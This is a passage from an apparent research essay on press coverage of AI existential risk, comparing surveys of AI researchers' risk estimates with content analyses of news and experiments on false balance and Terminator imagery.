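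Outlets that mentioned the 5% usually described it as low. The *Daily Mail* considered it relatively good news, as did the Finnish magazine *Tekniikan Maailma*, which explained at length why AI might not be very dangerous. *New Scientist* also found the figure less alarming than the social changes researchers expected. *Axios*, however, emphasised the risks, and one of TechRepublic's three main lessons was that AI could cause a global catastrophe and that people should guard against one. These descriptions come from AI Impacts, which helped run the survey and had its own view of how journalists should read it.

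Grace thought it deserved "special note" that a group of scientists saw a 5% chance of their own field leading to something close to extinction. She added that the number might not mean much, because people often misuse small probabilities. The reporters who called it low did not misquote anyone. They had to decide whether to treat it as a forecast that a good result was far more likely, or as a hazard that few engineers would tolerate.

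The same number was later reported in the opposite way. Grace and a new team published another survey with a median of 5%, unchanged since 2016, and in January 2024 headline writers announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described those headlines and suggested that the survey itself might lean towards alarm. Since 2016, ChatGPT had come out and AI had become a much bigger news subject.

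Coverage of the 2016 survey shows that the press was not uniformly alarmist. The *Daily Mail* found reassurance in a number that another newspaper might have illustrated with a picture of a Terminator. Most of these articles left out Russell's problem. AI Impacts' summaries of the articles don't mention any of them reporting that 70% of the respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, but the summaries are only a sentence or two long and could have left that out.

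### What researchers thought the public got wrong

Grace's team also asked some respondents about the public's misunderstandings about AI. Of the 118 people who answered, 74 described the misunderstandings they thought were most important. One team member sorted these descriptions into categories, and another checked the result. A description could count in more than one category.

The most common complaint, made by thirteen people (18%), was that the public underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress. Ten (14%) said that the public overestimated what existing systems could do. Eleven (15%) objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them. Seven (9%) said that fiction influenced people too much, and five (7%) blamed poor reporting. Six (8%) mentioned the expectation that AI would be human-like or sentient.

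Respondents thus mentioned fiction and the press, but not very often. That may understate how many researchers were annoyed by films or newspapers, since the question was open-ended and mentioned neither. Someone who wrote that the public expects conscious machines may well have blamed Hollywood without saying so. On the other hand, the question invited complaints about the public, and only two people said that the public was too relaxed about how far off strong AI was.

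The answers also don't fully fit Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people on all sides were annoyed for much the same reason. Many of these researchers objected to the whole idea of conflict between people and machines, whereas Yudkowsky expected something that would look like conflict, though without hatred. Replacing every picture of an android with one of a server would have addressed few of the complaints on this list.

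### How far to trust the answers

Around four-fifths of the people contacted in 2016 did not reply, and people with strong views may be more willing to fill in a survey. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by offering payment and leaving the subject out of the invitation. They then looked up 399 non-respondents, who had been in the field for an average of 11.1 years, against 8.6 for respondents. The non-respondents had also been cited more, about 4,500 times on average against about 2,700. Grace and colleagues called these differences small, but the survey did lean towards less established researchers. This may not have mattered much, because seniority made little difference to how people rated the worst outcome in the 2023 survey.

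Non-response bias was a harder problem for Müller and Bostrom, because Bostrom's name was on their invitation and some people refused on principle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. They chose 28 people who had not replied, pressed them by email and got three more answers, too few to show whether non-respondents held different views. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI sooner than that group's median, while the one from the philosophy conference expected it later than the median there.

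Small changes in a question's wording greatly changed the dates researchers gave. The 2016 respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better than people within 45 years. When the team asked others about every *job*, the figure was 122 years, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The 77-year gap shows that the researchers had no settled forecast.

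The probabilities of disaster may be just as unreliable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which one group, shown examples of rare events such as death by lightning and asked to answer in the form "1 in X", gave chances of extinction nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replied that a researcher who meant one in a million would probably have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave figures well above 5%. The reply is fair, but it does not show that a respondent who typed 5% had a good reason to prefer it to 1%.

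Most respondents had also given the subject limited thought. In 2016 a third said they had thought little or very little about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and only 8% had thought about it a great deal. This is a reason to doubt the precision of the answers, but it also makes it unlikely that they came from a few people committed to warning about AI. AI Impacts found that among those in the 2023 survey who had thought least about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was still 5%.

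The people who ran these surveys had a stake in the argument. Bostrom was one of the leading people warning about AI risk, while Etzioni had publicly rejected the warnings. The Future of Life Institute helped to pay for the 2016 survey, and Dafoe, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote Russell's reply to Etzioni. Nobody without a stake had yet asked a large sample of AI researchers about existential risk. However, the exact wording of the questions is public, and readers can check that the 2016 survey let respondents say that Russell's problem was not real.

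### The researchers in the middle

These weaknesses rule out precise claims, but some of what the press implied was wrong by a wide margin. In the typical article, one person expected catastrophe and another called the worry baseless. In 2016, 5% of respondents put Russell's problem among the most important in the field and 11% said it was not a real problem. The other 84% were in between, and an article that quoted one person from each end would have left them out.

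Boykoff and Boykoff found that climate reporting gave a small minority as much space as a large majority. In AI stories, two small groups, those who warned of the risk and those who dismissed it, could take up all the space. An editor would have had to add a third person, who thought the problem was real, expected AI to be good on the whole and put other work first. Cutting the space given to either of the other two would not have fixed the story.

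The surveys most strongly contradict the writers who claimed, as Popular Science's did in 2015, that people in the field were not worried. Most researchers in the 2016 survey thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance. Etzioni's remark at Palm Springs in 2018, that the case for worrying *now* was a fringe argument among AI scientists, is somewhat better supported. Only 8% thought Russell's problem deserved more work than other problems, but another 28% thought it deserved as much, so "fringe" is too strong.

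Ng was closer to the typical researcher's view than most of the people reporters quoted. His comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars described misalignment poorly, but a majority of researchers agreed with him that other work was more valuable for the time being. Reporters who used Ng as the opposite of Bill Gates presented a view near the middle of the field as an extreme one.

The surveys of researchers also didn't support articles that treated disaster as likely. The median respondent thought good outcomes were much more likely than bad ones. Hawking's statement that AI "could" end the human race is compatible with a 5% chance, but a headline announcing the rise of the robots implies a much higher one. The surveys didn't support stories that made superintelligence sound imminent either. None of Etzioni's 80 Fellows expected it within ten years.

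Reporters could not have known all of this in 2015. When *Popular Science* and *Fortune* divided researchers into camps, only one of these surveys existed, Müller and Bostrom's, whose respondents included 29 leading authors. By the time the *New York Times* described the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg in 2018, the 2016 results had been public for about a year.

### How opinion has changed since 2019

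Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both times, as in 2016. The other answers moved closer to the views of those warning about AI. The median chance of an *extremely good* outcome fell from 20% to 10%. The share who wanted more safety research rose from 49% to 70%, and the share who called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% to 54%. The date by which researchers expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

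Even so, 55% of the researchers asked in 2023 said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently believed both that the public was confused and that the danger was real. In both 2016 and 2023, few thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems.

Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, were much less worried than AI experts. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, while the AI experts in the same study gave 3%, according to Grace and colleagues. Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting may lead to different answers, and neither group could draw on experience of such an event.

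Some well-known researchers publicly changed sides. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton signed it seven years after taking part in Etzioni's poll, where his answer was anonymous. Yoshua Bengio, who in 2019 still thought superintelligence was very far off, also signed.

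These signatures made it much harder to say that only outsiders worried about extinction. They have the same limitation as Alexander's list, since a statement attracts people who agree with it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most researchers were more worried about other things. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

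O'Donovan and colleagues offered this as a corrective to media attention to existential risk, and criticised AI Impacts for asking researchers to put probabilities on extinction as if they had special knowledge of the future. But the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The categories in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues were also narrow. Another 4% of answers named alignment and control, 2% advanced AI and 1% the loss of human agency. Adding these to the 3% means that at most about a tenth of the answers, still a small minority, concerned something close to the warners' argument.

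AI Impacts in turn criticised the London survey for its low response rate, which it put at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues gave a rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the questionnaire, and accepted that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

Some of the written answers resemble complaints from a decade earlier. One researcher worried about how people would use AI far more "stupid" than HAL or Skynet for their own benefit, not about a rogue superintelligence. Another complained that people either overhyped AI or treated it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

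The newest survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers a wider range of dangers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They estimated that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of these risks would each have a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. These numbers look far more alarming than those from 2016, but this survey sets a lower threshold for "catastrophe", which would include a financial loss of more than $100 billion that humanity could survive.

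## How common was this kind of coverage?

Terminator pictures and headlines about robot uprisings are easy to find if you look for them, just as Scott Alexander found worried researchers by looking for them. Such examples prove that editors used these pictures and headlines, but not how often. Finding that out requires a count across a large set of articles chosen without regard to what they say about danger. Several teams did this for news about AI, and most found the coverage more hopeful than the complaints suggest.

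### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The most detailed count came from Ethan Fast, a researcher at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz, the head of research at Microsoft, whose views reporters had contrasted with Bill Gates's. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) started with more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016 and kept every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in total.

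Fast and Horvitz then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 15 cents for each paragraph they read. Three workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any hopes and concerns it expressed from a list. One concern was "loss of control", which the list illustrated with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*. Fast and Horvitz averaged the ratings, dropped the paragraphs that were not about AI, and grouped the rest by article and year. They classed an article as optimistic if its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale and pessimistic if it was below.

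Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The newspaper wrote much more about AI from late 2009 onwards, but optimistic and pessimistic articles increased together, so the warnings from Musk and Hawking did not make its coverage more pessimistic overall. However, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles between 2010 and 2015. The association with "science fiction" had peaked in the early 1990s.

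The finding about optimism is more reliable than the one about loss of control. Workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic, but a ratio of two or three to one would hold up despite a lot of random disagreement. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, fewer than eight times a year on average. The newspaper published far less about AI in the 1980s, so a handful of paragraphs could have changed the starting share against which the tripling was measured.

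Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph as expressing a concern if at least one of the three workers had ticked it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by judging every ticked paragraph themselves. The one-vote rule was right 81% of the time. Requiring two votes removed all the mistakes but lost 41% of the genuine paragraphs, and requiring three lost 82%. They chose one vote because many of the concerns were rare and they did not want to lose examples.

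Fast and Horvitz did not repeat this test for loss of control, which is more open to interpretation than a military drone. If a fifth of the loss-of-control labels were wrong throughout the period, the share of articles would be too high in every year, but the increase would still be real. The increase would be an illusion only if workers wrongly applied the label more often to recent articles than to old ones. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit comments, where mentions of loss of control rose similarly between 2010 and 2015. This suggests that the increase was not limited to one newspaper, although the program would have learned any mistakes in the labels.

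Some mentions of loss of control were sober, but they added as much to the count as stories about killer androids. One example in the paper is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control". It apparently described a meeting of a panel that Horvitz himself had chaired with Bart Selman.

### The "Terminator Syndrome"

Many people in AI believed that negative coverage, particularly *Terminator* imagery, was to blame for the public's fears. Garvey and Maskal thought this belief was itself a problem. They called it the "Terminator Syndrome" because it could terminate a conversation between scientists and the public before it began. Researchers who expect a story to run with a picture of a killer android have a good reason not to talk to the reporter.

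To test whether coverage of AI was negative, researchers used sentiment analysis, in which software scores a text as positive or negative based on its language. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), they examined the *New York Times* from 1956 to 2018 and a much broader set of outlets over three months in 2017 and 2018. They found no negative bias in either.

This is good evidence against the claim that the press was generally hostile to AI. It is a poor test of the complaint about Terminator pictures, because the software analyzed only text. It is also an imperfect measure of fear, because ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture whether a text is optimistic or pessimistic about the future, which is partly why Fast and Horvitz used human readers. For example, a report that a brilliant program had delighted its makers by outwitting them would contain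 many positive words, but some readers would still find it alarming.

Nguyen and Hekman used different material from Garvey and Maskal. They applied sentiment analysis to a mixture of specialist and established outlets and found that the tone became gradually more negative during the 2010s. The two studies give quite different impressions of the decade, but they do not strictly contradict each other, since coverage can become less positive without becoming negative.

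Headlines can also give a different impression from the articles beneath them. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, analysed nearly 70,000 recent headlines about AI and described a fear of AI that news helps to spread. Garvey and Maskal, by contrast, had described the belief that the news was frightening as a syndrome. The two studies covered different years, but they could have produced different results even from the same articles. For example, the BBC put a headline about reining in AI research on a fairly accurate report of the Future of Life Institute's letter. A study of headlines would count that as a restriction on a dangerous technology, while a study of the full text might find a hopeful article about research that benefits mankind.

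### What an average leaves out

Suppose a newspaper publishes a hundred articles about AI in a year. Ninety are about products, companies and medical research, and most of these are positive. Ten are about existential risk, and all ten carry a picture of the Terminator. Coverage would be positive on average, but Yudkowsky's complaint about how the press illustrated existential risk would still be correct.

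*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware study of three major newspapers and a cable news network, found something like this combination. Most of the stories were positive about AI, and the two most common ways of presenting it were as social progress and as "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science". The sample was small, but it shows that a frightening portrayal of AI can be common even when coverage is favourable overall.

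Russell's complaint was broader than Yudkowsky's, because he said the media put a Terminator on anything to do with AI. An average over all AI news is more relevant to his claim and gives some reason to think he was exaggerating. It cannot settle the matter, since a cheerful article about a new product may also have a picture of a menacing robot at the top.

Tone is also different from accuracy. Russell's story about a machine that uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere is as gloomy as a tabloid story, but a newspaper that printed it would be reporting his argument correctly. A cheerful article could falsely tell readers that no serious researcher was worried.

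A measure of tone can even be misleading when coverage is falsely balanced. An article that quotes one person predicting catastrophe and another calling the idea ridiculous may score as neutral, because the alarm and the reassurance cancel out. Boykoff and Boykoff found false balance in climate reporting only because they recorded which views each story contained and how much attention it gave to each.

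None of these teams recorded how often reporters paired someone warning about AI risk with someone dismissing it, or counted the pictures in stories about existential risk. The later German study did count pictures, but its 818 images came from AI news of every kind.

Researchers have more recently begun to count mentions of particular dangers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorts articles from several countries by the risks they mention, using a list developed at MIT, and finds that the proportions vary by risk and country. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* finds that language about danger and risk became relatively more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The number of articles about AI had also risen so much that almost any related topic got more space. We can't infer from either result how often the press wrote about such dangers in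 2015.

### Counting killer robots

The best count of a single frightening theme comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for words associated with four ways of presenting AI: as a competition, an economic gold rush, a threat to jobs, or a matter of "killer robots".

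Only 480 articles, about 0.4% of those that mentioned AI, used the killer robots frame. Its share peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame. Imbrie and colleagues noted that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was especially active that year, which was also the year of the open letter on autonomous weapons. They thought *Slaughterbots* might explain a smaller increase in 2017. By 2020 the frame was the rarest of the four.

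A share of 0.4% sounds negligible, but much of the material was not journalism. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, supplied 28% of the articles that mentioned AI, and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied another 15%. Companies do not usually announce that their products may kill people. The rate was very different at a newspaper, as a rough calculation from the figures that Imbrie and colleagues give for individual sources shows:

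| Source | Share of all articles mentioning AI | Articles using the killer robots frame | Approximate rate within the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire | 28% | 27 | 0.08% |
| Morningstar | 8% | 4 | 0.04% |
| *Forbes* | 6% | 43 | 0.6% |
| *New York Times* | 3% | 121 | 3% |
| All sources | 100% | 480 | 0.4% |

The *New York Times* published a quarter of the killer robots articles. It used that frame more often than any of the other three frames, as did *Slate* and *The Christian Science Monitor*. Even so, about 97% of the *Times* articles that mentioned AI did not use it. The search left out the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and The Verge, and it included only American sources, so the results don't cover the British tabloids.

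The search terms are another problem. Imbrie and colleagues defined the frame as coverage of autonomous weapons, but they also counted articles containing "existential risk" or "threat to humanity". A careful review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could therefore count as an article about killer robots. Because their figure combines autonomous weapons with existential risk, as many headline writers did, it can't measure how often the press confused the two.

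Keyword searches also miss relevant articles. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles and found six (2.4%) that their search should have caught, which they considered a small number. But if the search missed the same share of the roughly 122,000 articles in which it found no frame, it overlooked about 2,900, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found for all four frames together. Six articles are too few for a firm estimate, but the true share of killer robots stories could easily be higher than 0.4%.

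The team left "terminator" out of the search because it brought up too many irrelevant articles. The word still appeared in 71 of the 480 articles about killer robots, or about one in seven. These articles mentioned Elon Musk more often than any other person.

### What journalists told the House of Lords

In 2017 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, began an inquiry into AI and asked journalists about their own work. On 10 October it called Rory Cellan-Jones of the BBC, Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* and Andrew Orlowski of The Register, according to UK Parliament's *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI*. Nick Bostrom appeared before it an hour earlier.

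In 2017, Cellan-Jones said that he felt partly responsible for the hype because he had interviewed Stephen Hawking three years before. The House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records him saying that Hawking had told him AI "was likely to kill us all in 40 or 50 years' time". In the BBC's report of the interview, Hawking had said that full AI "could" end the human race, so Cellan-Jones's summary made the claim more certain and added a date.

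He defended the British media's coverage as broad and generally sensible, "with the occasional bout of alarmism". He had searched the BBC's recent stories that weekend and found about one a day on AI, including one about Chinese peach farmers who had brought in experts to help sort their fruit. His impression matches the larger counts, though an employee's quick search is weaker evidence than a content analysis.

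Cellan-Jones also explained why the alarm came in bouts. If he told the editor of the BBC's evening news that AI would have a huge effect on health care, the editor would answer, "Yes, but what happened today?" A famous physicist's warning or the release of an open letter happens on a particular day, unlike a long argument about badly chosen goals. This helps explain why the press covered the argument mainly through such events.

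O'Connor told the committee that an article with robots or artificial intelligence in the headline was guaranteed to get twice as many clicks, and that some organisations were probably tempted to chase them. She also said that tabloids did not offer a subtle view of AI or of anything else. If she was right, studies of the *New York Times* are a poor guide to what tabloid readers saw.

Many AI researchers who gave evidence for the House of Lords report *AI in the UK* (2018) believed that the public had an unduly negative view of the technology. They blamed Hollywood and sensationalist, inaccurate reporting, a view close to the one Garvey and Maskal criticised. Some witnesses feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, and some also said that the coverage drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from more immediate problems.

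Others thought researchers shared the blame. Kathleen Richardson, a professor, and Nika Mahnič told the committee that scientists exaggerated AI's potential in order to win large grants. David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media but asked why researchers were not working with journalists to get the right stories published.

The committee accepted part of the complaint. It wrote that a non-specialist could be forgiven for picturing AI as a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions", because of how popular culture and the media represented it. But it concluded that coverage was extensive, important and only "occasionally" sensationalist, and that the government should not interfere with it. It judged how often coverage was sensationalist largely from the testimony of researchers, who wanted public support for their field,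 and journalists, who were assessing their own profession.

### Was the press too friendly to AI companies?

The journalists also described hype that had nothing to do with killer robots. Cellan-Jones read the committee some subject lines from his inbox, such as "AI wearable solutions for ageing population". O'Connor said companies that had once called their work "big data" now called it AI because they knew journalists were more likely to open the email.

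A content analysis from the same period suggests that many of these companies got the attention they wanted. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI coverage by six mainstream British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. A third of the sources came from industry, and most of those were chief executives or other senior managers. Industry supplied six times as many sources as government and nearly twice as many as universities.

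The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that outlets often amplified companies' "self-interested claims about AI". They presented the technology as a competent answer to problems from cancer to coffee delivery and rarely asked whether it was the best one. This is almost the opposite of the complaint about Terminators. Newsrooms without a specialist are likely to find it easier to use a press release than to check it, and J. Scott Brennen, who led the study, linked the coverage to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting.

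Health reporting was especially positive. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* includes an analysis of 90 newspaper articles, mostly British, about AI in health research and care. Of these, 78 (86.7%) were positive, eight were balanced and four were negative. All 17 articles about using AI to predict patients' health were positive. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, a separate analysis of news coverage, found that the coverage rarely acknowledged ethical, legal or social problems.

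The choice of sources probably explains some of this. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied three leading American daily newspapers and found that their tone was generally cautious and that they paid more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. But the tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. Critics objected that reporters gave people who dismissed existential risk as much space as those who warned of it, but the more common problem in product stories was that nobody responded to the company's claims.

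Both complaints can be true of the same newspaper because they are about different articles. A business reporter might copy a company's claims about a medical program on the same day that a colleague put a Terminator picture above Hawking's latest warning. Both articles could lead readers to think that machines were more capable than they were, which was one of the most common misunderstandings that researchers named in the 2016 survey.

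The British figures make it hard to argue that warnings about superintelligence dominated AI news in 2018. Brennen and Nielsen found that 12% of articles mentioned Musk, a lot for one person, but he also ran companies that used AI, so many of those mentions may have had nothing to do with his fears about AI. People who shared those fears had their own reason to dislike the product stories, since a reporter who relied on the company selling a system was unlikely to ask whether it had the right objective.

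## Did the coverage mislead readers about what experts thought?

The coverage misled readers about expert opinion only if it gave them a false belief about what AI researchers thought. Counting articles cannot show whether that happened. Nor can asking readers for their own view of AI, because someone can fear AI while knowing that most researchers are calm.

Many people probably read such stories. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the House of Lords that robots in a headline doubled the clicks. If that is right, readers saw these stories more often than a count of articles suggests. It is harder to establish whether the stories changed what people believed about experts' views, and the best experiments on that question are about other subjects.

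### Film critics and economists

Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested whether two conflicting comments distort people's sense of expert opinion even when they can see how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, began with film critics. Participants saw a table of the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews for each of ten unnamed films, then estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Critics had mostly liked five of the films and had been lukewarm or divided about the other five. One group also read a line from each film's most positive review and a line from its most negative one, and Koehler told them he had chosen the lines that way.

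The clashing comments made people slightly worse at telling the two kinds of film apart. Koehler ran the experiment three times and found differences between the groups of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. The largest difference came from the version that made participants rate each comment, so they could not skip any. In that version, people who read the clashing comments gave the good films an average of 84, while people who saw only the table gave them 89. Both groups gave the mediocre films about 54.

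Afterwards, people who had read clashing comments also thought the critics agreed much less in general. That result is harder to interpret because Koehler asked whether "the reviews" of a film often disagreed. The two reviews these people had read did disagree, so some of them may have been describing only those two.

Another group read two typical, moderate comments and perceived more agreement among the critics than people who saw only the table did. Quoting two people from the middle can therefore also mislead readers by hiding a real disagreement. An editor who replaced Elon Musk and Andrew Ng with two mildly concerned researchers would have risked this error.

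Koehler's second experiment is closer to a news story. He gave each of 393 people one of four statements about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the statements and divided on the other two. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, while 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. Some participants also read one comment from each side.

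The comments clearly reduced how much agreement people saw on the two near-unanimous statements, but made little difference to the two divided ones. This contrast accounted for about 3% of the variation in the answers that other factors did not explain. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the near-unanimous statements to guide government policy. But the comments had no reliable effect of this kind when Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, so they seem to have changed people's general impression more than their numerical estimates.

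Koehler did not test why this happens, but two of the explanations he suggested are relevant to stories about AI. One is that people find it hard to discount a comment even when they know that someone chose it for being unusual. The other is that two opposed comments may lead people to sort all the experts into two camps, and so to guess that the camps are about equal in size.

Koehler acknowledged that earlier studies had given mixed results. Several found that balanced articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism made readers think experts were less certain. In a 2004 experiment, however, adding a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. In another experiment, pairs of conflicting articles made readers less certain about one scientific controversy and more certain about a second.

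### One article about climate change

Climate change allows a cleaner test, because about 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) divided 714 Americans into five groups and asked them what percentage of climate scientists agreed. Before answering, four of the groups read a mock news article in which some scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and others rejected it. Three of those four read a short text before the article.

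| What people read | Average estimate of scientific agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| Balanced article only | 63.5% |
| An explanation of how false balance misleads, then the article | 70.0% |
| A statement of the 97% agreement, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both the explanation and the statement, then the article | 83.9% |

The article lowered the average estimate by 5.4 percentage points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant. Estimates from people who had read nothing were already 28 points too low. Years of earlier coverage may have caused some of that gap, but one more balanced article added fairly little to it. The article had no significant effect on whether readers themselves accepted that people were causing climate change, or on the policies they supported.

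Telling people the 97% figure changed their estimates far more than the article did. Readers who saw the figure first still guessed too low, but their estimates were much more accurate than those of people who had read nothing.

The correction in that experiment came before the article, but Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) tested one that came afterwards. In three experiments, people shown the view of someone who rejected the consensus on climate change perceived less agreement among experts, even when a statement of the consensus view accompanied it. It made no difference whether that person had relevant expertise. The effect disappeared when people then read a statement about where the weight of evidence lay. Rapp and Imundo concluded, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), that such statements could let reporters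 quote fringe voices without making a settled matter look controversial.

### How far this applies to AI

These experiments make it plausible that quoting someone who warned about AI alongside someone who dismissed the risk affected what readers thought AI researchers believed, but they do not show how large the effect was. Koehler's participants had the exact figures in front of them, while most newspaper readers had no figures for AI researchers, so two quotations could have influenced them more. The quotations could also have been useful, because readers who assumed that all experts agreed would have learned otherwise.

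Koehler found a distortion mainly where experts agreed, and AI researchers agreed on some questions but not others. In the 2016 survey by Katja Grace and her team, 89% of respondents thought that Stuart Russell's problem was real. That is close to the 86% of economists who supported surge pricing for taxis, the other near-unanimous statement in Koehler's experiment. But the AI researchers were divided on how important Russell's problem was. Koehler's results therefore suggest that paired quotations would have misled readers most about whether researchers thought there was a problem at all.

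Dismissers often complained that Stephen Hawking and Musk had no training in AI. If readers of AI stories treated expertise as Imundo's participants did, they would not have discounted the two men much for that. But her study concerned climate change, which is politically contested in the United States, and people may respond to climate experts differently than to other experts.

### Tests of killer robots and Terminators

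Few people who complained about robot pictures and headlines had evidence that these changed anyone's mind. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on a closely related question, whether science fiction shapes opinion about autonomous weapons. They summarised it on the website Good Authority.

Young and Carpenter gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television shows, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected those views. Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey analysis by Carpenter had also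 found that the label did not matter, and she concluded that the weapons themselves frightened people.

Only the keenest science fiction fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and the difference was larger when the questions about films came first. Young and Carpenter could choose the order of the questions but not who had watched the films, so the fans may have differed from other people in some other way. Changing the order is also a weak test of the influence of a film that most people already know. If *The Terminator* had shaped someone's opinion decades earlier, that influence would be present whichever questions came first.

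Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the pictures in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020 they showed 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity" (almost what Hawking had told the BBC), some read both, and some read neither. The researchers separately varied the pictures: none, virtual assistants such as Siri, friendly-looking real robots, or menacing film machines. The last set showed a Terminator, the Skynet logo, and Ultron, a villain from the *Avengers* films.

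They then measured support for developing AI, funding it and not banning it, on a scale from 0 to 4. The pictures alone had no significant effect, but they did in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw the film machines with the sentence about the end of humanity to 2.70 among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful sentence. The combined effect was small, explaining about 1% of the variation.

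This partly defends picture editors, because a Terminator picture above a story about a new translation program may do little to turn readers against AI. But editors also used Terminators above stories about human extinction, and support was lowest when the two were combined. Bingaman and colleagues showed people a sentence or two and a few pictures only once, so they could not measure the effect of seeing such pictures for years.

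Their experiment also did not test Russell's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection, that the Terminator gave people the wrong idea of the danger. A reader could support AI research just as strongly after seeing the picture and still come away thinking the worry was about machines that hate people.

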